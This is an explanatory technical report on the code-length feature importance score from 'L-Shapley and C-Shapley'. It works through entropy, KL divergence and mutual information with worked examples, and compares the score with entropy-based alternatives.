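# Feature importance measured as the expected bits needed to encode a model's output

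## Predictions as probability distributions, and code length in bits

A feature importance score measures how much some part of a model's input contributes to the model's output. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a code-length score, which treats the output as a message and counts the bits needed to send it to a receiver who knows only part of the input. Understanding this score requires some background on what a classifier outputs and how information theory turns probabilities into message lengths.

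### Classifiers, features and importance scores

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews. Most modern classifiers give every class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A review might get 0.93 for "negative" and 0.07 for "positive". These probabilities form the model's output distribution, written P(Y|x), where x is the whole input and Y is the class. It is called the full prediction in this report.

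The model's probabilities need not match real frequencies. Of all the reviews that get 0.93 for "negative", perhaps only 80% are negative. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* that neural networks are known for this kind of overconfidence. An importance score computed from P(Y|x) therefore measures which features affect the model's output, whether or not that output is accurate.

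The same paper gives a small example of what an explanation misses when it covers only the model's best guess. Two features, X and Z, take random values between 0 and 1, and the outcome follows a bell curve with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best guess is X, so a method that explains only the best guess gives Z no importance, even though Z determines how far off the guess is likely to be. An explanation of the whole distribution also covers Z's effect.

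A feature is one piece of an input, such as a column in a table of patient records, a word in a text, or a pixel in an image. An input with d features is a list x = (x_1, ..., x_d). Chen and colleagues use a line from a film review, "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Each word is a feature, so d is 9. A feature subset S is any selection of positions, and x_S is the list of values at those positions. If S = {3, 4}, then x_S is "not heartwarming".

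The subset prediction P(Y|x_S) gives the class probabilities when only the features in S are known. When S is empty, it is the base-rate prediction P(Y), the model's average output over all inputs. An ordinary classifier accepts only complete inputs, so in practice the subset prediction must be estimated. The definitions require only that it exists.

Some importance methods produce one ranking for a whole data set, while others, including the code-length score, score the features separately for every input. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built an artificial data set that shows the difference. The first feature's values cluster around 3 and −3. In one cluster, features 2 to 5 determine the class probabilities; in the other, features 6 to 9 do. A ranking for the whole data set has to list all nine features as relevant, but for any single input four of them have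 no effect, and a good per-input score should put those four near zero.

Users ask for per-input scores to learn which parts of an input drove the model's prediction for it. The demand is greatest where a wrong prediction can do serious harm, and Chen and colleagues give medicine, financial markets and criminal justice as examples. A doctor might want to check that a diagnosis depends on the lesion in the scan and not on a label the hospital printed in the corner. A score for a subset of features rates the subset as a whole. Dividing that score among individual features requires another rule, usually the Shapley value from game theory.

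### Why an outcome of probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree in advance on a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, for every possible outcome. The sender sees the outcome and transmits its codeword. If some outcomes are more common than others, giving them the shorter codewords reduces the average message length. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer strings for Q, X and Z.

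The receiver also has to know where one codeword stops and the next begins. Hambly (2025), in *Information Theory*, shows that this fails if the numbers 1 to 6 are written in ordinary binary, as 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and 110. The string 110 could mean 6, or it could mean 1 followed by 2. A prefix code prevents this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can read each outcome as soon as its last digit arrives.

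The standard example comes from Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded the field. Four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

| Outcome | Probability | log₂(1/probability) | Codeword | Codeword if all four were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 00 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 | 11 |

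A receiver who gets 0110100 can split it in only one way, into 0, 110, 10, 0, which decodes to A, C, B, A. The length of each codeword in the fourth column is exactly log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the outcome.

Shannon also gave a method for constructing these codewords. He listed the outcomes from most to least likely and, for each one, added up the probabilities of those before it. The sums here are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, or 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111 in binary. The codeword for an outcome with probability p is the first log₂(1/p) digits after the point, with log₂(1/p) rounded up if it is not whole.

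The reason for the logarithm is that short codewords are scarce. Once a code uses the codeword 0, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all possible strings are gone. The codeword 10 removes another quarter. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh draw this as a budget of size 1, from which a codeword of length L takes a share of 2^(−L). The Kraft inequality is the rule that a prefix code cannot overspend:

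Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all the codewords.

Conversely, any set of whole-number lengths that fits within the budget belongs to some prefix code. McMillan later showed that the same limit holds for every code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity, so using only prefix codes never requires longer codewords.

The codewords in Shannon's code use 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the entire budget. Shortening D's codeword from three digits to two would raise the total to 1.125, so another outcome would need a longer codeword to bring the total back within the budget. The average code length is shortest when each outcome's share of the budget equals its probability. An outcome with probability p then gets a codeword of length L, where 2^(−L) = p, so L = log₂(1/p). Conversely, choosing a set of code lengths in effect assigns a probability to each outcome. *Recursive Language Models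 Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that assigning an outcome the probability P is equivalent to encoding it in −log₂ P bits, up to rounding.

Hambly derives the same formula without codes, by asking how surprising an event is. Surprise should vary smoothly with the event's probability p and fall as p rises. The surprise of two independent events occurring together should be the sum of their individual surprises. Only the logarithm of 1/p meets all three requirements, and the choice of base sets the unit.

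Under Shannon's source coding bound, no code can average fewer bits per outcome than the average of log₂(1/p), and some prefix code always comes within one bit of that average. A code can use fewer than log₂(1/p) bits for particular outcomes, for instance by giving a rare outcome a short codeword, but large savings are unlikely. By a result of Barron's, included in the Cambridge University Press textbook chapter *Preliminaries*, the probability that an outcome's codeword is more than *a* bits shorter than log₂(1/p) is at most 2^(−*a*). The probability of saving more than 10 bits is therefore less than one in a thousand.

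The probabilities in Shannon's example are all powers of 1/2, so the ideal code lengths are whole numbers of bits. Ideal lengths are usually fractional. An outcome with probability 0.9 has an ideal length of about 0.15 bits, but a codeword must have at least one binary digit. For two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal average is 0.47 bits, so a code that uses one digit per outcome is more than twice as long as the ideal. Classifiers often make predictions this confident, and rounding would obscure the differences that an importance score is supposed to measure.

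Encoding many outcomes together avoids this problem. Taking the 0.9/0.1 outcomes in pairs, with codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits for the four possible pairs, reduces the average length to 0.645 bits per outcome. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, encodes the whole message as one binary fraction. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, narrows it with each outcome in proportion to that outcome's probability, and sends a fraction inside the final interval. Hambly proves that for n independent outcomes from the same distribution, the message averages at most two bits more than the ideal, which is negligible per outcome when the message is long. So a length of 0.15 bits has a practical meaning as an average over a long stream of outcomes.

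To measure feature importance, we can calculate the code length directly from the model's probabilities, without encoding or transmitting anything. Compression researchers use the same shortcut. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that a model's average log probability is enough to estimate how well it would compress a recording, without building the encoder. From here on, "code length" always means the ideal value, log₂(1/probability), with no rounding.

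### Entropy, cross-entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Let p be the distribution that the outcomes really follow, with p(y) the probability of outcome y. The entropy of p is the average code length when the code fits p:

H(p) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

For Shannon's four outcomes, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. Shannon mentions a machine that computes the digits of π, which don't need to be sent because a second machine could compute them at the other end. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is then log₂ n bits for n outcomes, or 2 bits for four.

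The sender may not know p, or may have built the code for some other distribution q. The average code length is then the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/q(y))

The outcomes still occur with the frequencies in p, but q determines the length of each codeword. For example, a sender who wrongly assumes that A, B, C and D are equally likely would use the two-digit codewords in the last column of the table. Every outcome then takes 2 bits to encode, so the cross-entropy is 2 bits, while a code fitted to the true probabilities would average 1.75 bits.

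The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the waste:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)) = H(p, q) − H(p)

In the example it is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits per outcome. The sum gives the same answer term by term. A contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, since the equal-probability code spends one bit too many on it. B contributes nothing. C and D contribute −1/8 each, because they cost two bits where a fitted code would spend three. The savings on C and D never outweigh the loss on A. KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. (Some books call it "relative entropy". Shannon used that term for something else, the ratio of a source's entropy to its maximum, which is 7/8 here.)

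The order of p and q matters, although both orders give 0.25 bits in this example. Sending equally likely outcomes with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes an average of 2.25 bits, when 2 would be enough. In an example from Hambly, the two orders give different results. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that always lands heads. A code built for q has no codeword of finite length for tails, so KL(p‖q) is infinite. A code built for p uses one bit per toss, but the coin that always lands heads needs none, so KL(q‖p) is 1 bit.

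Real code lengths differ from the ideal ones only by rounding. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that the average length of an arithmetic code is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus two bits. The entropy and KL divergence sum to the cross-entropy, which developers also minimise when they train a language model. This is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes current training as a search for the greatest compression.

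All of these formulas work with any logarithm base. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. The natural logarithm gives nats, which most machine-learning software uses. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 1.75 bits is about 1.21 nats. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the features.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an input X and a class Y that vary together, with p(x, y) the probability of seeing the pair, it is

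I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Suppose the four outcomes are classes, and a yes-or-no feature shows whether the class is A. Half the time the answer is yes and nothing remains to send. Otherwise the class is B, C or D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and encoding it takes 1.5 bits on average. So H(Y|X) is 0.75 bits and the mutual information is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit. That bit is the first digit of Shannon's codeword, which a receiver who knows the feature no longer needs.

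Mutual information is never negative, so an extra feature cannot make the class harder to predict on average, though it can for a single input. If a model usually gives one class a high probability, one odd word in a review can make it split the probability between two classes, which raises the entropy of its prediction for that review. Watson and colleagues write H(Y|x), with a lowercase x, for the entropy at one input, and H(Y|X) for the average over all inputs.

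## Definition of the score: minus the expected code length given some of the features

For an input x and a feature subset S, the code-length score is

v_x(S) = E[ log₂ P(Y|x_S) ] = Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x_S)

where the sum runs over the classes y, and Y is a random class drawn from the full prediction P(Y|x). In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen and colleagues write the quantity inside the average as −log(1/P(Y|x_S)). This is the same number, but it shows the code length. In a code built for the subset prediction, the class Y costs log₂(1/P(Y|x_S)) bits. The score is minus the average cost, so a shorter code means a higher score.

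The score is minus the cross-entropy H(p, q), where p is the model's prediction given all the features and q is the same model's prediction given only the subset.

### The sender and the receiver

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the model and know how often different inputs occur. The sender sees a whole film review, while the receiver sees only the words in S. They communicate as follows:

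1. The sender runs the model on the whole review and draws a class at random from the full prediction. If the model gives 0.93 to "negative" and 0.07 to "positive", the draw comes out "negative" 93% of the time.
2. The sender and the receiver each work out the subset prediction from the words in S, and build the same code from it.
3. The sender transmits the codeword for the class.

The sender knows better probabilities than the receiver but can't build the code from them, because the receiver couldn't decode the message. The message contains only a class, not the model's list of probabilities, as the phrase "encoding the model's output" might suggest.

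Suppose the words in S alone give a prediction of 0.8 for "negative". The codeword for "negative" is then 0.32 bits long and the one for "positive" is 2.32 bits long. The average length is 0.93 × 0.32 + 0.07 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits, so the score is −0.46. If S contains only the word "heartwarming", the subset prediction might be 0.9 for "positive". The sender would then usually have to transmit "negative", which has a probability of only 0.1 under the receiver's code, and the average length would be 3.10 bits.

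The score depends on what the subset prediction is, and Chen and colleagues say only that it is the distribution "induced" by restricting the model to x_S. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey and unified theory of methods that explain a model by withholding features, contains a proof that the laws of probability leave just one choice once the distribution of inputs is fixed:

P(Y|x_S) = E[ P(Y|X) | X_S = x_S ]

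In words, we keep the known features fixed and average the model's outputs over every combination of values the other features could take. We weight each combination by its probability given the known features.

### Splitting the code length into entropy and KL divergence

Part of the code length comes from the model's own uncertainty about the class, and the rest comes from what the receiver doesn't know. To separate them, write the logarithm of the subset prediction as

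log₂ P(y|x_S) = log₂ P(y|x) − log₂( P(y|x) / P(y|x_S) )

and average both sides over the full prediction. The first term on the right becomes minus an entropy, and the second becomes minus a KL divergence:

v_x(S) = −H(P(·|x)) − KL( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x_S) )

The dot stands for all the classes together. For the review above, the entropy of the full prediction is 0.37 bits. If a receiver gets a probability of 0.8 for "negative" from the words in S, the expected code length is 0.46 bits, so the missing words add about 0.10 bits. When S contains only "heartwarming", the missing words add 2.73 bits.

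Entropy and KL divergence are never negative, so the score is never positive. With the complete feature set, the subset prediction is the full prediction, so the KL divergence is zero and the score reaches its maximum, −H(P(·|x)), which is −0.37 for this review. A smaller subset reaches this maximum only if its subset prediction equals the full prediction.

The entropy term doesn't involve S. Within one input, the KL term alone determines which subsets score higher and by how much. Watson and colleagues use this fact to show that the code-length score is equivalent to SHAP-KL, a method by Jethani and colleagues that uses minus the KL divergence as its score. Adding a feature j to S changes both scores by the same amount:

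Σ P(y|x) log₂( P(y|x_S, x_j) / P(y|x_S) )

The decomposition holds even for an inaccurate model, because its derivation doesn't use the true label. *Explaining by Removing* defines a variable Z, a label drawn from the model's output, and derives the score as a constant minus a KL divergence between two distributions of Z. If the model is optimal, Z and the true label have the same distribution given x, so the score also describes the real outcome.

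A KL divergence can be infinite, as it was for the code that had no codeword for tails, but it is finite here if the features take discrete values and x is an input that can occur. The subset prediction is an average over possible inputs, including x. Let w be the weight of x in that average, which is the probability of the missing features' values given the known ones. Then P(y|x_S) is at least w × P(y|x) for every class, so the KL divergence is at most log₂(1/w). This limit is the number of bits it would take to send the missing features. For example, a receiver who lacked only one fair coin flip would need at most one extra bit.

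### An example with two bits

We can calculate every score for a model as small as the logical AND of two bits. Let the inputs a and b be independent fair bits, and let the model output 1 with certainty if both are 1 and 0 with certainty otherwise. All four inputs are equally likely, so the base-rate prediction is 1/4 for output 1 and 3/4 for output 0. If the receiver knows only that a = 1, the output depends on b, so the subset prediction is 1/2 for each output. If the receiver knows that a = 0, the output must be 0.

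| Input (a, b) | Output | No feature | a only | b only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.415 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.415 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.415 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.811 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The full prediction is always certain, so its entropy is zero and each score is minus the KL divergence. At (1, 1), a receiver who knows neither feature gives output 1 a probability of 1/4, so encoding it takes 2 bits. Learning each feature shortens the code by 1 bit. These scores also reach the limit from the previous paragraph, since sending the two missing features would take 2 bits.

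At (1, 0), the output is 0. A receiver with no features gives that output a probability of 3/4, so encoding it takes log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Learning that a = 1 lowers the probability to 1/2 and increases the code length to 1 bit. The code is 0.585 bits longer even though the feature's value and the prediction based on it are both correct. This happens because a = 1 makes output 1 more likely, and b = 0 is needed to rule it out. A larger subset can therefore have a lower score than a smaller one, although no subset can score higher than the complete set.

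Learning a raises the average score over the four inputs from −0.811 to −0.5. The gain of 0.311 bits is the mutual information between a and the output.

### Why the class comes from the full prediction

Watson and colleagues also study a similar-looking score, −H(Y|x_S), the negative entropy of the subset prediction. Here the class being encoded comes from the subset prediction instead of the full prediction. This score measures how confident the receiver is, whether or not its prediction resembles the model's.

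Given only the word "heartwarming", the receiver assigns probability 0.9 to "positive", so the entropy score is −0.47. If the two classes are equally common, both scores are −1 with no words. The word therefore raises the entropy score, even though it points away from the model's prediction, and lowers the code-length score to −3.10. The two scores also disagree in the AND example at (1, 1). Learning a = 1 lowers the entropy score from −0.811 to −1 because the receiver becomes less sure of the output, but it raises the code-length score from −2 to −1 because the probability of the model's actual output doubles.

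*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) uses another entropy-based score to find which inputs make a forecast uncertain. The score is the entropy of the model's prediction for each complete input, averaged over the unknown features. This avoids subset predictions, which are hard to compute. But for AND, the output is certain for every complete input, so the average entropy is zero for every subset, and neither a nor b gets any credit. That makes sense if the goal is to find where the model's uncertainty comes from, because this model has none. The code-length score measures how much of the model's prediction a receiver could work out from the known features, and both bits matter for that.

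### What a score of zero means

The code-length score is at most zero. It is zero only if the full prediction is certain and the known features are enough to reach that same prediction. The known features then fully determine the output, so the message needs no bits. An uninformative feature usually scores well below zero.

Chen and colleagues do not always keep to this zero point. They say that "not" should score about zero on its own because it then has no positive or negative sentiment, though it matters a great deal in "It is not heartwarming". A word's importance does depend on the words around it, but a score of zero doesn't follow from their definition. If the classes are balanced and "not" is uninformative, the subset prediction is 1/2 for each class. Encoding either class then takes one bit, whatever the full prediction is, so the score is −1.

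With more classes, an uninformative word scores even lower. The same paper also uses news articles in four equally common categories and Yahoo! Answers questions in ten. If a model's average output matches these class frequencies, an uninformative word scores −2 on the news articles and −3.32 on the questions.

Zero does mean "uninformative" after subtracting the score of the empty set:

v_x(S) − v_x(∅) = Σ P(y|x) log₂( P(y|x_S) / P(y) )

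This difference is the number of bits that the features in S save compared with knowing nothing. For "not" it is −1 − (−1) = 0, as Chen and colleagues expected. For the complete review, where "negative" has probability 0.93, it is −0.37 − (−1) = 0.63 bits, the KL divergence between the full prediction and the base-rate prediction. A negative difference means that the features make the code longer, as *a* does at (1, 0). The Shapley value uses only differences between scores, so the choice of zero point doesn't affect the credit it gives each feature.

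The starting point v_x(∅) also changes from one input to another. In the AND example, it is −2 at (1, 1) and −0.415 everywhere else, because output 1 is rarer. Comparing raw scores across inputs can therefore be misleading, since a score of −1 is better than the starting point at (1, 1) but worse at (1, 0).

Even after the subtraction, an informative feature can score zero. Suppose the classes are balanced, and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.75 from the full review and 0.92 from one harsh word alone. The word shortens the code for "negative" and lengthens the code for "positive". The expected code length is 1.00 bits, the same as with no words, because the word moved the prediction a lot in the right direction, but too far.

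Watson and colleagues prove that the probability distributions that produce such exact cancellations have measure zero, so a distribution picked at random would almost never be one of them. But they warn that near-cancellations may be quite common in finite samples because of statistical noise.

### Where the score came from

Researchers measured the importance of single features in bits well before 2018. In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed the "information difference", which for a chosen class y is log₂ P(y|x) minus log₂ of the probability of y when feature i is unknown. This is the number of extra bits needed to encode y for a receiver who knows every feature except i, compared with one who knows them all.

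Removing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other's information. At (0, 0) in the AND example, either bit is enough to show that the output is 0, so removing just one leaves the code length at zero, and each bit gets an information difference of zero. The scores for whole subsets show what the two bits contribute, since the code length is 0.415 bits with neither bit and zero with either one.

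Chen and colleagues arrived at the expected code length in *Learning to Explain* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2018) while working on a different problem, how to select a fixed number of features, k, separately for each input. They proved that choosing the k features with the shortest expected code for each input also maximises the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output.

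*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* scores each subset of features by minus the expected code length of the model's output given those features. The minus sign is needed because the Shapley value treats each subset's score as a payoff to divide among the features, so higher scores have to be better. Chen and the same three colleagues presented this version in 2019 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

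Watson and colleagues trace SHAP-KL to INVASE, which learns to select a small set of features by minimising the KL divergence from the full prediction to the subset prediction, plus a penalty for each feature it keeps. Jethani and colleagues dropped the penalty and scored each subset by minus the KL divergence.

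## Certain predictions and near-uniform predictions

The code-length score compares two predictions, so it depends on how confident each one is and whether they agree. It is easiest to calculate when the predictions are certain or uniform. A prediction is certain if it gives one class a probability of 1, and uniform if it gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. Most real predictions fall between these extremes, but many are close to one of them.

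### Scores at the extremes

In this table, y* is the class that has probability 1 when the full prediction is certain. The last column gives the scores for two classes when the "certain" subset prediction has a probability of 0.99 instead of 1.

| Full prediction | Subset prediction | Score | Score with 0.99, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of y* | Certain of y* | 0 | −0.01 |
| Certain of y* | Certain of another class | −∞ | −6.64 |
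| Certain of y* | Uniform | −log₂ K | −1 |
| Uniform | Certain of any class | −∞ | −3.33 |
| Uniform | Uniform | −log₂ K | −1 |

A uniform subset prediction scores −log₂ K whatever the full prediction is, because all the classes have equally long codewords.

When the full prediction is certain, the sender always transmits y*, and the average has only one term:

v_x(S) = log₂ P(y*|x_S)

The full prediction has no entropy in this case, so the score is also minus the KL divergence. *Foundations of Inference* (2010) interprets this divergence as the surprise at finding one outcome instead of any of the alternatives. The score is 0 if the subset prediction gives y* a probability of 1, and it falls by one bit each time that probability halves. It is −1 at a probability of 0.5, −3.32 at 0.1 and −6.64 at 0.01. The score has no lower limit.

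The score doesn't depend on how the subset prediction divides the remaining probability. With three classes, the subset predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both score −1 if y* is the first class, even though their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

When the full prediction is uniform, the sender transmits each class equally often:

v_x(S) = (1/K) Σ log₂ P(y|x_S) ≤ −log₂ K

When the full model's prediction is uniform over K classes, the score cannot exceed −log₂ K. This limit follows from Gibbs' inequality, which Kirsch and Gal (2021) prove in a general form in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*. Only a uniform subset prediction reaches the limit, and the score falls as the subset prediction becomes more confident. With two classes, it is −1.21 for a subset prediction of 0.75/0.25, −1.74 for 0.9/0.1 and −3.33 for 0.99/0.01. The score falls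 quickly because the unlikely class's codeword lengthens by much more than the likely class's shortens. At 0.99/0.01, the likely class's codeword is 0.99 bits shorter than under a uniform code and the unlikely class's is 5.64 bits longer, yet the sender needs both equally often.

An informative feature can also save no bits when the full prediction is 50/50, because the penalty is the same whichever class the subset prediction favours. In one such example from Watson and colleagues, learning one feature moves the probability of class 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and both values score −1.03.

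### When a certain subset prediction must be right

The two rows with a score of −∞ cannot occur if the subset prediction is exact. An exact subset prediction is the average of the full predictions for all inputs that share the known features. If this average gives a class a probability of 1, then so must the full prediction for every such input that can occur, including x, and the score is zero.

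The guarantee is weaker when the subset prediction is nearly certain. Suppose the words in S give "negative" a probability of 0.99. Across all reviews containing those words, the full predictions then give "positive" an average probability of 0.01. So at most 2% of these reviews can have a full prediction of 50/50, which scores −3.33, and at most 1% can be certain of "positive", which scores −6.64.

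An estimated subset prediction can assign zero probability to a class that the full prediction allows, which makes the code length infinite. This can happen with a common shortcut that replaces the missing features with a reference point, such as padding, and runs the model once on the result.

### How Chen and colleagues describe the score

Chen and colleagues give the correct formula but describe it with the wrong sign. They say that a subset scores zero if it leads the model to predict with certainty, and that the score is "larger" if the prediction is nearer to uniform. But zero is the highest possible score. If both predictions become more uniform together, the code length grows and the score falls.

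Even with the sign corrected, the description doesn't always hold. Suppose the full prediction is certain of "negative" and the subset prediction gives "negative" a probability of 0.1. The code length is then 3.32 bits. Changing the subset prediction to 50/50 makes it more uniform, but the code length falls to 1 bit because "negative" now has a higher probability.

The description fits the entropy of the subset prediction much better, since entropy ranges from zero for a certain prediction to log₂ K for a uniform one. The code length has no maximum. When the subset prediction is certain, the code length is zero only if the full prediction agrees with it. Exact conditioning guarantees this agreement, but estimation may not.

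The two quantities are equal on average. If we average the full predictions of all inputs that share x_S, we get the subset prediction. The receiver's code is the same for all these inputs, so we can average the score in the same way:

E[ v_X(S) | x_S ] = Σ P(y|x_S) log₂ P(y|x_S) = −H(P(·|x_S))

When the prediction from a subset of features is confident, the model's output takes few bits to encode on average over the inputs that share those feature values. The code for a particular input can be much longer or shorter than that average.

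### Two clues that agree or conflict

A small example shows how far a single input can be from the average. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two clues, A and B. Each clue points to the correct class with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent given the class. The model uses these facts to calculate the correct probabilities.

With one clue, the model assigns probability 0.9 to the class the clue points to. If both clues point to the same class, its probability is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. If they point to different classes, they cancel out and each class has probability 0.5. The table gives the code-length score and the negative-entropy score, −H(Y|x_S), for each subset.

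| Known clues | Code-length score, clues agree | Code-length score, clues conflict | Negative entropy, clues agree | Negative entropy, clues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A only | −0.191 | −1.737 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| B only | −0.191 | −1.737 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| A and B | −0.095 | −1 | −0.095 | −1 |

When the clues agree, clue A alone shortens the code from 1 bit to 0.191 bits, and clue B saves only another 0.096 bits. When they conflict, clue A makes the code 0.737 bits longer than with no clue, because the receiver assigns one class a probability of 90% but the sender transmits the other class half the time.

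The negative-entropy score for one clue is −0.469 in both cases, because it depends only on what the receiver knows, and the receiver cannot tell whether the missing clue agrees. The code-length score also depends on the missing clue, through the full prediction. The clues agree for 82% of inputs and conflict for 18%, so the average code-length score is 0.82 × (−0.191) + 0.18 × (−1.737) = −0.469, which equals the negative-entropy score, as expected from the formula for the average.

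The code-length score measures how well a clue predicts the model's output for this particular input. A clue that is right 90% of the time gets a low score here because a receiver with only that clue would be far too confident. Averaging the score over many inputs shows how reliable a clue is in general, and on average each clue saves 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The low scores for single clues also distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. If both clues were worthless, the full prediction would again be 50/50, but every subset would score −1. When the clues conflict, having no clues or both clues still scores −1, but having only one scores −1.737.

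The savings from successive clues must also add up to the total, or we could not divide it among the features. Kirsch and Gal compare two ways to measure what an observation adds. "Information gain" is the fall in entropy, and "surprise" is the KL divergence from the new prediction to the old one. They prove that information gains from successive observations add up to the total gain, while surprises generally do not add up to the total surprise.

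The conflicting clues show how surprise and information gain differ. Learning clue A changes the prediction from 50/50 to 90/10, a surprise of 0.531 bits. Learning clue B changes it back to 50/50, a surprise of 0.737 bits. These sum to 1.268 bits, although the total surprise is zero because the prediction ends where it started. The information gains, 0.531 and −0.531 bits, do sum to zero.

Changes in the code-length score also add up. Here they are −0.737 and then +0.737 bits, which sum to zero. They are also based on KL divergences, but both divergences are measured from the same full prediction, so only the receiver's code changes between steps. The drawback is that a single step can be negative, unlike a surprise.

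### How many bits all the features save together

The complete film review saved 0.63 bits compared with no words at all. For any input, the total saving is

v_x(all) − v_x(∅) = KL( P(·|x) ‖ P(Y) )

Watson and colleagues prove that the features' Shapley values sum to this total. The total is never negative, even if some subsets score worse than the empty set. Its size depends on how far the full prediction is from the base rates, so a confident prediction can have a small total and a uniform prediction can have a large one.

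| Base-rate prediction | Full prediction | Bits saved by all features | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K equally common classes | Certain | log₂ K | log₂ K |
| 99% / 1% | Certain of the rare class | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 99% / 1% | Certain of the common class | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 50% / 50% | 52% / 48% | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 2.33 | −0.92 |
| 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 6.50 | 0 |

When the classes are equally common, the total measures how confident the model is. A certain prediction saves 1 bit with two classes and 3.32 bits with ten. With two classes, a prediction of 52% saves almost nothing because it is so close to the initial 50%.

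A total of only 0.0012 bits is hard to divide meaningfully among the features. Features may have large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, and errors in the estimated subset predictions could easily exceed the total. Expressing each feature's contribution as a percentage of the total would also give very large numbers.

The 52% figure comes from Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*. They imagine a model that gives a hospital patient a 52% probability of dying, and a clinician who has time to read only the most important parts of the patient's notes. Suppose half the patients in the data died, and the passages pointing towards death would alone lead to a prediction of 90%. A receiver with only those passages needs 1.67 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a receiver with no notes. The code-length score penalises this selection because it leaves out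 the evidence for survival. Jethani and colleagues want an explanation to highlight both kinds of evidence in suitable proportions, so that the clinician gets the same impression as from the full notes.

The total would be very different if only 2% of patients died. The same 52% prediction would then save 1.95 bits, because the notes would have raised the patient's predicted risk 26-fold. The prediction would still be almost as uncertain as possible, even though the notes had provided a great deal of information about this patient.

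Entropy can miss the contribution of features when a class is rare, as the last two rows of the table show. If a class has a base rate of 1%, the prediction is already nearly certain without any features, and evidence for the rare class at first makes it less certain. Suppose one feature raises the probability of the rare class from 1% to 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. With no features, the first feature and both features, the negative-entropy scores are −0.08, −1 and −0.08, so the two features together appear to contribute nothing. The corresponding code-length scores are −6.58, −1 and −0.08, so each feature saves bits.

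Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure how much a neuron's activity reveals about a stimulus. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* covers rare stimuli and an information measure based on the fall in entropy. When a rare stimulus is present, weak early evidence for it can make this measure negative, even though the evidence raises the probability of that stimulus.

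*Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2007) gives an example in which the two kinds of measure rank the same inputs in opposite orders. The example uses a place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular place. In the model, a rat is on a track with six equally likely positions. The cell fires about 20 times per second at one position, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and is silent at the other five.

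Here the position corresponds to a feature, and the firing rate to the outcome the feature helps predict. The firing rate is perfectly predictable at the five silent positions but varies at the active one. The active position is therefore the least informative of the six when measured by the fall in entropy, but by far the most informative when measured by the KL divergence from the cell's average activity. The latter result matches the usual view that the cell signals this position.

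Bezzi cites proofs that, among measures for single stimuli that average to the mutual information, only the KL divergence is never negative and only the fall in entropy is fully additive. The KL divergence suits questions about how much the prediction changed, and the fall in entropy suits questions about how much more certain it became.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

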